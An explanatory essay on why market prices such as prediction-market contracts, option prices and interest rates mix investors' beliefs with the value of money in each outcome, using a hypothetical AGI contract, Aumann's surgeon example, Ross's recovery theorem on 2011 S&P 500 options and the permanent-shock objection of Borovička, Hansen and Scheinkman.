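# Risk-neutral and real-world probabilities: what asset prices and AI investment reveal about expectations of AGI

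## State prices, risk-neutral probabilities and real-world probabilities

A risk-neutral probability is a number that economists calculate from market prices. A real-world probability is the chance that investors actually assign to an outcome; finance researchers also call it the natural, physical or subjective probability. The two differ whenever an extra dollar is worth more to investors in some outcomes than in others. For example, homeowners will pay more for fire insurance than the average payout because money would be worth more to them after a fire. A probability of fire calculated from the premium alone would therefore be too high. Option prices, bond yields and betting odds also reflect both how likely an outcome is and how much money is worth to people if it happens.

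The mixture matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work, and of transformative AI, meaning AI with large and lasting effects on living standards or survival. AGI has no past occurrences from which to estimate its probability, so some economists have turned to markets, where people lose money when they are wrong. They have looked for signs that investors expect AGI in long-term interest rates, the share prices of AI companies, and the largest technology firms' spending on data centres and chips. All of these depend on how likely investors think AGI is, and also on how much a dollar would be worth to them if it came. The second factor is a modest correction for most events, but it may be very large for AGI, which could make investors much richer or much poorer.

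### The price of a dollar in one outcome

The basic unit is the state price, which is today's price of one dollar received only if a given outcome, or "state", occurs. Economists also call it an Arrow-Debreu price, after Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu. Claims that pay in only one state seldom trade, but investors can often build them out of ordinary securities, as Dybvig and Ross (2003) explain in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*. A government bond pays in every state and a share pays different amounts in different states, so a suitable combination can pay in one state alone. Contracts on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi come closer to pure state claims, since they pay $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) treats the price of such a contract as the market's risk-neutral probability of the event.

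Risk-neutral probabilities are state prices divided by their total, so that they sum to one. That total is today's price of a certain dollar, because someone who buys the claim on every possible outcome is certain to receive a dollar. In an example from Dybvig and Ross, three equally likely outcomes have state prices of 30, 20 and 40 cents. A certain dollar therefore costs 90 cents, and the risk-neutral probabilities are 33%, 22% and 44%, although each outcome's real-world probability is one third. The probabilities are called risk-neutral because an investor who was indifferent to risk and held them as beliefs would pay exactly the observed prices.

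An investor's choice between consuming now and buying a contingent dollar shows why equally likely dollars can have different prices. Suppose the investor consumes c₀ today, will consume c₁ if the outcome occurs, and gives the outcome a probability π. Marginal utility, written u′(c), is the value to the investor of one more dollar of consumption. It is normally high when the investor is poor and low when the investor is rich. Buying the claim at the state price q means giving up q dollars of consumption today, which lowers utility by q × u′(c₀). The expected gain is β × π × u′(c₁), where β is a discount factor, usually a little below one, for having to wait.

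If the gain exceeds the cost, the investor should buy more of the claim, and if it falls short, less. Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, makes this the starting point for the pricing of every asset: at the optimum, the utility lost today equals the utility expected later. For the contingent dollar that means

q × u′(c₀) = β × π × u′(c₁)

and, after dividing both sides by u′(c₀),

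q = β × π × u′(c₁) / u′(c₀).

A state price is a discount factor times a real-world probability times a ratio of marginal utilities. The stochastic discount factor, or pricing kernel, is the state price divided by the real-world probability, which here equals β × u′(c₁) / u′(c₀). It is called "stochastic" because it depends on which outcome occurs. An outcome's risk-neutral probability is higher than its real-world probability if its stochastic discount factor is above average, and lower if the factor is below average. The Minneapolis Fed's *Optimal Outlooks* gives the standard example of a deep recession and a boom that are equally likely. Resources are scarcer in the recession, so a claim to a dollar paid in the recession costs more than a claim to a dollar paid in the boom.

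The equation describes an investor with beliefs and tastes, but analysts can find the state prices without knowing either. Dybvig and Ross set out the theorem behind this. If prices leave no arbitrage, meaning no chance of a gain without cost or risk, then positive state prices exist that account for the price of every traded security. The theorem's only assumptions about probabilities and preferences are that investors agree on which outcomes are possible and prefer more money to less. This is convenient for a bank that has to price an option, but it is a problem for a forecaster, because prices that analysts can calculate without knowing anyone's beliefs are a poor guide to those beliefs.

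### A contract that pays if AGI arrives

As an example, a contract pays one dollar if AGI arrives within, say, ten years and nothing if it does not. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. An investor thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive in time. If it does not, the investor's consumption stays at today's level. Marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar, is proportional to consumption to the power −γ, where γ (gamma) is risk aversion, or how fast that value falls as consumption rises. Here γ is 2.

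If AGI would double the investor's consumption, a dollar received in that outcome is worth 2⁻² = ¼ as much as a dollar received without AGI. If AGI would halve consumption, the dollar is worth (½)⁻² = 4 times as much as one received without AGI. Each outcome's weight is its probability times the value of a dollar in it. The discount factor β multiplies both weights, so it cancels when each weight is divided by their sum.

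| | AGI doubles consumption | AGI halves consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a dollar if AGI arrives (no AGI = 1) | 0.25 | 4 |
| Weight on AGI | 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Weight on no AGI | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 |
| Risk-neutral probability of AGI | 0.075 / 0.775 ≈ 10% | 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 63% |

The belief is 30% in both columns. Someone who read the risk-neutral figure as a forecast would conclude that investors thought AGI unlikely in the first column and more likely than not in the second.

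In practice an observer sees the price and has to infer the belief. Odds make this calculation easy, because the risk-neutral odds equal the real-world odds times the value of a dollar with AGI relative to a dollar without it. Suppose the risk-neutral probability is 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. If AGI doubles consumption, the relative value is 0.25, so the real-world odds are 0.43 / 0.25 = 1.71, a probability of about 63%. If AGI halves consumption, the relative value is 4, so the real-world odds are 0.43 / 4 = 0.11, a probability of about 10%. An investor who thinks AGI probable and expects to profit from it could therefore accept the same price as one who thinks it improbable and fears for their livelihood. Neither would want to trade, and an observer could not tell from the price that they disagreed. Whether AGI would make investors richer or poorer is uncertain, and some models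 of AI share prices assume that it makes them poorer.

The risk-neutral probability also depends on γ. With γ at 1, the 30% belief becomes a risk-neutral probability of 18% if consumption doubles and 46% if it halves. With γ at 5, the figures are 1% and 93%. Economists disagree widely about the value of γ. *The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2015) reports measures of aggregate risk aversion that range from two or three to 500, depending on the model and the data.

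### Outcomes in which money is useless

The richer AGI would make the investor, the less the contract's price reflects how likely the investor thinks AGI is. Suppose the investor is 90% sure that AGI will arrive and multiply consumption by ten. With γ at 2, a dollar in that outcome is worth a hundredth of a dollar without AGI, and the risk-neutral probability is 0.009 / 0.109, about 8%. If AGI would multiply consumption by a hundred, the risk-neutral probability is below 0.1%. As the multiple grows without limit, the value of an extra dollar and the state price both approach zero, however likely the investor thinks AGI is.

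Extinction also makes the state price zero, since a dollar paid after humanity has died out is of no use to anyone. The last term in the formula is then zero, so β × π × 0 is zero whether π is 1% or 99%. In an online essay on interest rates and AI, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that nobody has a reason to save for a year in which everyone will be dead, and that people who expect to be "wildly rich" have little reason either.

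Such beliefs can still affect other prices when the state price is zero. A bond pays in every outcome, so its price falls if investors think money will be useless in some of them. In the example, ignoring impatience, a 30% chance of extinction would cut the price of a guaranteed dollar from $1.00 to $0.70, while the price of the AGI contract would stay at zero whatever the chance. This effect raises interest rates, and Chow and colleagues base their argument on it.

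The problem also arises with a single person's bets. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a foreigner who consults a local expert to predict an election. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but regards that victory as such a disaster that no payoff would matter afterwards. The expert will therefore bet nothing on the candidate, and a foreigner who relies on the expert's bets will get the election wrong.

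### One price and two unknowns

Existing prediction markets also have many defects. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of Kalshi contracts on inflation, lists trading fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, limits on how much one can trade, and stale quotes. It also cites evidence of favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to overpay for unlikely outcomes. In addition, traders have to lock up their stake until the contract settles, sometimes long after any real uncertainty has gone. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) finds a persistent discount that varies with the time left to settlement. For a contract on AGI, which might take a decade to settle, that discount could be substantial.

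Deeper trading and better data would reduce all of these distortions and give a more accurate estimate of the risk-neutral probability, but the gap between that and the real-world probability would remain. The AGI example had no fees, delays or mispricing, yet a price implying a 30% risk-neutral probability was consistent with investors believing the real-world probability was either 10% or 63%.

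State prices alone cannot reveal real-world probabilities because there are more unknowns than equations. Each outcome's state price is the product of two unknowns, the real-world probability and the stochastic discount factor, and the only other condition is that the probabilities add up to one. Two outcomes give three equations for four unknowns, and a hundred outcomes give 101 equations for 200 unknowns, so a more detailed set of contracts widens the gap. With only two outcomes, an analyst who knew the stochastic discount factor for a world without AGI could divide that outcome's state price by it to get the probability of no AGI, then subtract from one to get the probability of AGI. But that knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the prices. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) states the general result that nobody can separately identify probabilities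 and stochastic discounting without additional assumptions.

Options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, confirm this in a market with far more trading than any prediction platform. Ross observes that the risk-neutral probability of a 25% fall within one month, extracted from option prices, is higher than the historical frequency of such falls. The option prices fit two explanations. Investors may think crashes are more likely than history suggests, or they may hold the historical view and pay heavily for protection because a crash is when they would most need the money.

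In finance, real-world probabilities are investors' beliefs, which can be mistaken. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* considers an economist who trusts a statistical model and studies a market whose participants hold wrong beliefs. The economist would mistake the participants' errors for movements in the stochastic discount factor. An AGI contract that seemed too cheap might therefore reflect either the low value of a dollar in a rich future or investors who underestimate the chance of AGI. An economist convinced that AGI is near could easily mistake the second for the first.

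Some decisions do not require separating the two factors. *Optimal Outlooks* argues that policymakers should base their outlooks on risk-neutral probabilities, because in weighing costs and benefits they should give a dollar more weight in outcomes where dollars are scarce. The San Francisco Fed's *Optimal Policy and Market-Based Expectations* describes the more common view that these probabilities can mislead because they combine investors' views of the real world with their attitudes to risk. A fund that wants to insure itself against AGI is in the policymaker's position and needs the state price, while someone who wants to know when AGI will come needs the real-world probability on its own.

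### Bets and beliefs

The same difficulty arose earlier in decision theory, where scholars tried to define a person's beliefs by the bets the person would accept. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its classic form in 1954. He proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain postulates, they can be represented by a utility function, which measures how much the person values each prize, and a single probability for each event. But as Baccelli explains, the probability is unique only if a given prize has the same utility whichever event occurs. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility.

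The best-known counterexample comes from Aumann's letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as an appendix to his work on state-dependent preferences. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith's gravely ill wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon and has an expert opinion of her chances. A decision theorist tries to discover that opinion by offering him bets on the result. The probability the theorist infers depends on how much Mr Smith would value money as a widower.

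Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely, but would enjoy every dollar half as much if he were widowed. He then values a dollar paid on success at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and a dollar paid on failure at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He will therefore bet exactly like a man who values money equally in both cases and thinks the probability of success is two thirds. No one could tell the two men apart from their bets alone. The arithmetic is the same as for the AGI contract with a relative value of one half.

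If widowhood would instead make him cautious, the theorist could at least detect the problem from his choices. Suppose he values a sum x at x if his wife lives and at the square root of x if she dies. Compare a bet on her death, which he thinks is 50% likely, with a bet on some 10% event that can happen only if she lives. With a $100 prize he prefers the second bet, since 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × 10 is 5. With a $9 prize he prefers the bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 is 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 is 0.9. His choices seem to rank the two events differently depending on the prize, so no single set of probabilities fits them. If her death would leave him so devastated that money meant nothing, he would not pay a cent for any bet on it. As in the extinction case, Savage's method would then assign probability zero to an event that he considers as likely as not.

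Baccelli attributes the general rule to the economist Edi Karni. If one multiplies each outcome's probability by a positive number, which can differ between outcomes, divides the utility of every prize in that outcome by the same number, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, the new beliefs and tastes produce the same choices as the old. The state-price equation has the same ambiguity, because multiplying π by a number and dividing marginal utility by the same number leaves the price unchanged. Baccelli concludes that a person's willingness to bet on an event shows only that they give it a probability above zero. Betting choices do not even show which of two events the person thinks is likelier. Likewise, a positive price for the AGI contract would show that investors consider AGI possible, but little more without some view of what a dollar would be worth to them.

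Decision theorists have repaired the theory by using evidence beyond people's choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. Roughly, one asks Mr Smith how he would bet if he knew the odds were three to one. His answer shows what money is worth to him in each case, so his belief can then be inferred from his actual bets. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, point out that the hypothetical probabilities are arbitrary, so this system does not guarantee a unique belief, and they develop a different one that does. Karni and Schmeidler (2016), in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, refine the approach by using two sets of preferences, one over ordinary bets and one over lotteries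 whose prizes each combine an outcome and a reward. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way.

Market data show how investors traded, but not how they would have traded if they had known the chance of AGI to be 20%, so analysts have to fill the gap with an assumption. Ross describes the usual ones. Analysts can assume a utility function, as the AGI example did with a risk aversion of 2, and set its parameter by comparing the resulting forecasts with historical data. They can estimate the real-world probabilities from past frequencies and divide the state prices by them, which works for monthly stock returns but not for an event that has never happened. Or they can restrict the form of the stochastic discount factor, as Ross does in his recovery theorem, which derives both the probabilities and the discount factor from state prices alone.

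## The recovery theorem, applied to S&P 500 options in 2011

Ross, a financial economist at MIT, circulated the theorem in August 2011 and published it in the *Journal of Finance* in 2015. He proved that under three assumptions a complete table of state prices fits only one set of real-world probabilities and one stochastic discount factor. He applied the theorem to S&P 500 option prices for 27 April 2011 and compared the recovered probabilities with the market's history.

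### Prices from more than one starting point

The earlier count of equations and unknowns covered only the prices investors pay today. Ross adds the prices they would pay in every other state the economy could be in. Suppose an economy is always in either good or bad times. The chance of bad times next year is 10% if times are good now and 50% if they are bad. A dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in bad times as in good times, and the discount factor, which Ross writes as δ (delta), is 0.95.

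By the state-price formula, a claim bought in good times that pays a dollar if next year is bad costs 0.95 × 0.10 × 1.5 = $0.1425. A claim bought in bad times that pays a dollar if next year is good costs 0.95 × 0.50 × (1 / 1.5) = $0.317. The full table has four state prices, and each row adds up to the price of a guaranteed dollar next year.

| | $1 next year if times are good | $1 next year if times are bad | $1 next year for certain |
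|---|---|---|---|
| Price in good times | 0.855 | 0.1425 | 0.9975 |
| Price in bad times | 0.317 | 0.475 | 0.792 |

In good times, the risk-neutral probability of bad times next year is 0.1425 / 0.9975, or 14.3%, while the real-world probability is 10%. The interest rate is 0.25% in good times and 26% in bad times. Investors in bad times are short of money and have an even chance of being better off next year, so they need a high return before they will save.

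The four prices alone provide four equations for six unknowns: the chance of bad times from each state and a stochastic discount factor for each of the four transitions. With eleven states, QuantEcon's lecture on the theorem gives a count of 121 equations for 231 unknowns, so the theorem's assumptions have to make up the difference.

### What the three assumptions exclude

The mildest assumption is that prices leave no arbitrage. It rules out free money and ensures that no state price is negative.

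Ross also assumes that the economy can get from every state to every other, though not necessarily in one step. Mathematicians call the price matrix of such an economy irreducible. The assumption rules out an economy that splits into parts with no passage between them, where several sets of probabilities could fit the prices. It also rules out a state that the economy can enter but never leave, although Ross says in a footnote that an earlier draft extended the theorem to such a state.

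The third assumption, transition independence, does most of the work. Ross attaches a positive number h to each state and assumes that the stochastic discount factor for a move from state i to state j is

δ × h(j) / h(i).

In the standard model h is marginal utility, and transition independence holds if investors add up the discounted utility of each year's consumption. Under this assumption, the stochastic discount factor depends only on the two end states and the time taken. If the two-state economy goes from good times to bad and back, the two yearly factors are 0.95 × 1.5 and 0.95 / 1.5, and their product is 0.95². Apart from two years of discounting, a dollar is worth what it was before the recession. Transition independence therefore excludes investors who value a dollar differently after living through a recession. It also excludes recessions that leave everyone permanently poorer,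 which are central to the objection from Borovička and colleagues.

The framework also assumes that the number of states is finite and that prices may depend on the current state but not on the date. *Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops the assumption about dates, but it requires state prices for more future dates than there are states.

### The proof

Write p(i, j) for the price in state i of a dollar paid next period in state j, and f(i, j) for the real-world probability of that move. Under transition independence,

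p(i, j) = δ × [h(j) / h(i)] × f(i, j).

Let z(i) stand for 1 / h(i), which is high in states where an extra dollar is worth little. Solving for the probability gives

f(i, j) = p(i, j) × z(j) / [δ × z(i)].

The probabilities of all the moves out of state i have to sum to one. Adding up the right-hand side over j and multiplying through by δ × z(i) gives

p(i, 1) × z(1) + p(i, 2) × z(2) + … = δ × z(i),

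with one such equation for each starting state. In matrix notation, with P for the table of state prices, they are

Pz = δz.

A list of numbers z that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of P, and δ is its eigenvalue. If an asset pays z(j) in each state j next period, the left-hand side is its price today, which equals δ × z(i) when today's state is i. The asset's return on a move from i to j is z(j) / [δ × z(i)], so each real-world probability is the state price multiplied by this return.

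A matrix usually has several eigenvectors, but every entry of z must be positive because marginal utility is positive. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, an irreducible matrix with no negative entries has exactly one eigenvector whose entries are all positive, up to scale. The scale doesn't matter because the formula for f uses only ratios of z's entries. There is therefore only one possible δ and one set of probabilities.

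In the two-state economy an analyst can do the calculation by hand. With z set to 1 in good times and left unknown in bad times, the two rows of the price table give

0.855 + 0.1425z = δ

0.317 + 0.475z = δz.

These equations have two solutions. In one, z is 0.667 and δ is 0.95. In the other, z is −3.33 and δ is 0.38, which is impossible because it implies a 225% chance that good times continue and a −125% chance that they end. The first solution gives a marginal utility in bad times of 1 / 0.667 = 1.5 and a chance of moving from good times to bad of 0.1425 × 0.667 / 0.95 = 10%, as assumed at the start. It also gives the assumed 50% chance that bad times continue.

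### Where the risk aversion comes from

Ross's second theorem shows a limit of the first. If the interest rate is the same in every state, the recovered probabilities equal the risk-neutral ones, and investors appear not to care about risk.

In the state where a dollar is worth most, its value can only stay the same or fall, so a guaranteed future dollar is cheap and the interest rate is high. In the state where a dollar is worth least, its value can only stay the same or rise, so the interest rate is low. So interest rates can be equal in every state only if a dollar is worth the same in every state.

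Recovered risk aversion therefore depends on differences in interest rates between states. Suppose the risk-neutral probabilities in the two-state economy stayed the same, but a guaranteed future dollar cost $0.9975 in both good and bad times. Recovery would then put the chance of bad times at 14.3% instead of 10%. The error would be larger if the interest rate were lower in bad times than in good. If a guaranteed future dollar cost $0.96 in good times and $1.00 in bad, recovery would give 15.2%, and a dollar would appear to be worth less in bad times than in good.

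The last case is plausible, because central banks usually cut interest rates in recessions. Breeden (2024), in *Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities*, notes that the Federal Reserve cut its rate to near zero in December 2008, while share prices were collapsing. Ross concedes that his result "may seem strange", since economists routinely build models with risk-averse investors and a constant interest rate. He attributes the result to the finite list of states, but models without that limit have a different problem.

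### From option prices to state prices

A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike, on a given date. An option with a strike of 100 pays 7 if the index ends at 107 and nothing if the index ends below 100. Breeden and Litzenberger (1978), in *Prices of State Contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices*, showed how to get state prices from the way call prices change with the strike.

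Suppose calls with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 cost $8.00, $4.50 and $2.00. An investor who buys one call at 95, sells two at 100 and buys one at 105 pays 8 − 9 + 2 = $1. This position, called a butterfly spread, pays $5 if the index ends at exactly 100, less if it ends elsewhere between 95 and 105, and nothing otherwise. A fifth of the position pays at most $1 and costs 20 cents, which is approximately the state price of the index ending near 100. If the middle call had cost $5.00, the three prices would have lain on a straight line and the butterfly would have cost nothing. The state price is therefore the curvature of call prices across strikes, or formally the second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike.

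The method needs no model of how share prices move, but it magnifies errors. If the quote for the middle call is 5 cents too low, the butterfly costs $1.10 and the state price is 10% too high. The outermost strikes, which matter most for the probability of a crash, are especially difficult. Litzenberger, who was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs in the late 1990s, found that extrapolating prices beyond the traded strikes often gave results far from actual market prices. Breeden therefore uses only strikes within 20% of the current index and treats everything further out as a single state at each end. He finds that on 16 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the risk-neutral probability of a large fall in the S&P 500 over the next year reached 63.2%, the highest in data going back to the mid-2000s.

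Ross used a bank's quoted prices for options that trade directly between institutions, a market whose volume he says is a multiple of the exchanges'. In the working paper, he disclosed that he got the data from a financial firm under a non-disclosure agreement, and that he was a managing partner of an investment firm that managed options portfolios. He divided the index's possible levels into eleven states, from 36% below its current level to 57% above, and calculated state prices for each at three-month intervals up to three years ahead.

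### Estimating prices for states that have not occurred

Option prices on a given day give state prices from the current state only, which fill one of the eleven rows the theorem needs. There is no market for claims such as a three-month option that starts only if the index first falls by 24%. Ross infers the other rows from options with longer maturities.

In the two-state economy, for example, an observer in good times sees one-year state prices of 0.855 for good times and 0.1425 for bad times. The two-year price of a dollar paid in good times is 0.776. The route through a good first year contributes 0.855 × 0.855 = 0.731 to that price. The route through a bad first year contributes the remaining 0.045, which is 0.1425 times the unseen price, in bad times, of a dollar paid in good times a year later. That unseen price is therefore 0.045 / 0.1425, or about 0.317. The calculation works only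 if the same price table applies next year, which is why Ross has to assume that state prices do not depend on the date.

Dividing by a small state price magnifies any error in the data. If the observer reads the two-year price as 0.786, one cent too high, the unseen price is calculated as 0.387, and the recovered chance of bad times rises from 10% to 11.6%. This 1.6-point error is more than a third of the gap between the real-world and risk-neutral probabilities.

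Ross had 121 prices to estimate, and his starting weights were much smaller. The three-month state price for a 36% fall was half a cent. The one for a 57% rise rounded to zero and reached only 0.3 cents at three years. Longer options therefore contain very little information about prices in those states. Ross searched for the table that came closest to the observed state prices rather than solving the equations exactly, and he required the prices in each row to rise to a single peak and then fall. He defined each state by the level of the index alone, though he notes that volatility, the size of the swings that investors expect, should also be part of the state.

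Each row of the estimated table adds up to the price, in one state, of a guaranteed dollar three months ahead, so it implies an interest rate for that state. At the current index level the price is $1.00, a rate of zero. If the index is 43% higher, the price is $0.889, a rate of about 12% in a single quarter. If the index is 57% higher, the price is $1.088, a rate of about minus 8%. The last two rates are not believable for US dollars. Since recovered risk aversion depends on how interest rates differ between states, these errors directly affect the results.

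### The recovered probabilities

Ross compared the recovered distribution for the next six months with 5,000 six-month periods that he simulated by drawing months at random from 1960 to 2010. His table of state prices gives the risk-neutral probabilities of the same outcomes.

| Change in the S&P 500 over six months | Risk-neutral | Recovered | Past returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 32% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.08% |
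| Fall of more than 26% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Rise of more than 24% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.2% |

These figures suggest an answer to the earlier puzzle of why options that protect against a crash cost more than history seems to justify. The risk-neutral probability of a fall of more than 32% is almost thirty times the historical figure. Risk aversion explains a factor of about two, since the recovered value of a dollar after such a fall is 1.86 times its value at the current index level. If the recovery is right, the remaining factor of fifteen reflects investors' belief in April 2011 that a crash was much more likely than the record since 1960 suggested.

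The historical figure, based on four of the 5,000 simulated periods having a fall of that size, is probably too low, however, because drawing months independently breaks up runs of bad months such as those of 2008 and early 2009. Investors with a fresh memory of that crisis had reason to expect worse outcomes than those in the simulation.

The recovered expected return is about 6% a year, against 10% in the historical data, while the standard deviation is about 15% in both. Much of the gap in expected returns comes from interest rates. At a one-year horizon, the recovered return exceeds the interest rate by 4.3 percentage points, close to the historical 4.9. This risk premium shrinks at longer horizons and is negative from two and a half years, which would mean that investors accept a lower expected return on shares than on safe bonds. Ross attributes this to his state prices, which imply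 an interest rate of 7.93% at three years, well above the market rate at the time.

The value of a dollar declines steadily as the index rises, from 1.86 after a 36% drop to 0.22 after a 57% rise. If investors' consumption moved in proportion to the index, risk aversion would be about 1.4 over the drops and 3.4 over the rises. Both are near the low end of the range Ross reports from other methods. From the same recovered values, he calculates that no strategy based on public stock-market data should predict more than about 10% of the yearly variation in returns. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a strategy that did would be evidence that the market is inefficient.

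The recovered discount factor is less reassuring because it depends on whether the data are quarterly or monthly. Under the theorem, a set of state prices determines a single discount factor. On quarterly data it is 1.0018, or 1.007 over a year, which implies that investors slightly prefer to receive a given benefit later rather than sooner. On monthly data it is 0.9977, or 0.973 over a year, which Ross says is below one "as it should be". Ross calls the difference a warning about how sensitive the estimation is, and describes the whole exercise as indicative rather than conclusive. Jackwerth and Menner (2017), in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, later found that probabilities recovered from S&P 500 options did not fit the returns that followed.

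### Consumption that grows without bound

Ross also checked the theorem on an artificial economy in which investors have a risk aversion of 3 and a discount factor of 0.980, and the market has an expected return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20%. The theorem recovered all of these numbers. However, next year's consumption in this economy has the same distribution whatever its level today.

He then let consumption grow from whatever level it had reached, as it does in most economic models. State prices now depend only on the ratio of future to present consumption, the interest rate never changes, and infinitely many combinations of belief and risk aversion fit the same prices. With the numbers above and a standard deviation of 20% for consumption growth, these are four of them:

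| Risk aversion | Expected growth of consumption | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4% | 0.980 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.942 |
| 3 (the true value) | 8% | 0.980 |
| 4 | 12% | 1.062 |

A risk-neutral investor who expects consumption to shrink by 4% a year will pay the same price for every option as an investor with a risk aversion of 3 who expects it to grow by 8%. Ross traces the difficulty of separating expectations from risk aversion to the 1973 option-pricing formula of Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, which does not include the share's expected return.

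Cutting off the extremes restores a unique answer. QuantEcon's lecture puts a growing economy with the same numbers on a grid of eleven states and recovers the true probabilities almost perfectly. But the recovered risk aversion comes entirely from the edges of the grid, which exist only because the grid has to stop somewhere. In the middle, a guaranteed dollar costs 0.980 in every state, and an economy with that price everywhere would appear risk-neutral. At the edges, where consumption can move in only one direction, the price is 0.715 in the lowest state and 1.343 in the highest. Ross suggests trying different cut-off points to see whether the solution is stable.

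He also looks for conditions that would avoid cutting off the extremes. One is that growth prospects depend on the current state, for example through volatility, which tends to rise when share prices fall. Another is that the value of a dollar has limits. *Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators* (2014) reports that Ross later proved recovery for a continuous range of states when the stochastic discount factor has an upper limit and stays above some positive number.

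*The Martin Integral Representation of Markovian Pricing Kernels* (2015) gives a more general condition for recovery, which is possible if the variables that describe the economy keep returning close to their earlier values. If they drift away, an analyst has to choose among many solutions, and in actual financial markets at least one variable usually drifts away.

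## The objection from permanent shocks

Consumption is the clearest example of a variable that drifts away. It recovers fully from some losses, but after others it grows again from a lower level and never returns to its old path. Borovička and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2016) show that lasting gains and losses lead Ross's method to the wrong probabilities, because it counts investors' aversion to long-run risk as part of their beliefs.

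### A 2% chance of disaster

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a published paper. Each year, consumption falls by 20% with a probability of 2% and otherwise grows by 2%. The probabilities are the same every year, and the losses are permanent. Investors know the probabilities, and have a risk aversion of 4 and a discount factor of 0.98.

Compared with a dollar today, a dollar is worth 0.8⁻⁴ = 2.441 after a fall and 1.02⁻⁴ = 0.924 after a year of growth. The two state prices are therefore

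fall: 0.98 × 0.02 × 2.441 = $0.048

growth: 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.924 = $0.887.

A guaranteed dollar costs the sum, $0.935, so the interest rate is 6.9%. The risk-neutral probability of a fall is 0.048 / 0.935, or 5.1%.

To apply Ross's method, let the state be whether consumption fell or grew in the past year. The odds do not depend on the past, so both rows of the price table are the same, and the equations Pz = δz become

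0.048 z(fall) + 0.887 z(growth) = δ × z(fall)

0.048 z(fall) + 0.887 z(growth) = δ × z(growth).

The left-hand sides are identical, so z(fall) must equal z(growth), and δ is 0.935. A dollar then appears to be worth the same in both states, and the recovered probability of a fall is 0.048 / 0.935 = 5.1%, which is the risk-neutral probability. It implies a 41% chance of at least one fall in ten years, when the real figure is 18%, and expected growth of 0.9% a year instead of 1.6%.

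Recovery would succeed if the losses were temporary. Suppose consumption has no trend and is either normal or 20% below normal. The chance of a fall is again 2%, and a depressed economy has an even chance of returning to normal each year. A guaranteed dollar next year costs $1.008 in normal times and $0.691 in depressed times, so the interest rates are −0.8% and 45%. The method can use this difference to calculate that a dollar is worth 2.441 times as much in depressed times, and it recovers the correct 2%. After a permanent fall, investors are poorer but their prospects are the same as before, so the interest rate stays at 6.9% and the method cannot calculate their risk aversion.

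### The three parts of the stochastic discount factor

Borovička and colleagues trace the error using a formula from Hansen and Scheinkman (2006), in *Long Term Risk*, which *Econometrica* published in 2009. Write r(i, j) for the probability that Ross's method recovers for a move from state i to state j, and f(i, j) for the probability that investors actually assign to it. The method calculates r from the state price p:

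r(i, j) = p(i, j) × h(i) / [δ × h(j)].

The stochastic discount factor is p divided by f. Rearranging gives

stochastic discount factor = δ × [h(j) / h(i)] × [r(i, j) / f(i, j)].

The constant δ represents ordinary discounting. The ratio h(j) / h(i) depends on the two end states, and it cancels whenever the economy returns to where it began. The last ratio is the permanent component. Transition independence, Ross's main assumption, allows only δ and the h ratio, so it amounts to assuming that the permanent component always equals one.

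The permanent component averages one under the real-world probabilities, because multiplying r / f by f and adding up over all outcomes gives the sum of the r's, which is one. Its expected value next year is therefore always its value today, so it is a martingale and has no tendency to return to its earlier level after a shock. In the disaster economy it is 5.1 / 2 = 2.56 in a year of disaster and 94.9 / 98 = 0.97 in a year of growth. Two disasters multiply it by 6.5, and the economy has no recovery phase to undo that. As Borovicka, Hansen and Sargent explain in *Multiplicative Functionals*, the product over a whole history is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as likely that history is under the recovered probabilities as under the real ones.

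The permanent component cannot be identified from state prices. State prices determine δ, h and r, but r is the product of f and the permanent component, and any split of that product fits the same prices. Ross's method therefore still needs an assumption that does not come from market prices.

Hansen and Scheinkman used the same eigenvector before Ross, but they did not interpret the result as a belief. Borovička and colleagues call r the long-term risk-neutral probability. An ordinary risk-neutral probability includes the full adjustment for risk over one period, while r includes only the adjustment that remains over long horizons. An analyst who treats r as investors' belief will conclude that investors require no extra return for holding distant payoffs that grow with the economy.

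In the disaster economy, the extra return disappears under the recovered probabilities even at one year. If consumption today is $1, a claim on next year's consumption costs 0.048 × 0.8 + 0.887 × 1.02 = $0.943. Its true expected payoff is $1.016, a return of 7.7%, which is 0.7 percentage points above the interest rate. Under the recovered probabilities, its expected payoff is $1.009, a return of 6.9%, the same as on a safe bond.

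### Which models have a permanent component

The disaster economy uses standard power utility, and any model that combines power utility with lasting shocks to consumption has a permanent component. That component disappears only if consumption fluctuates around a trend that investors know in advance.

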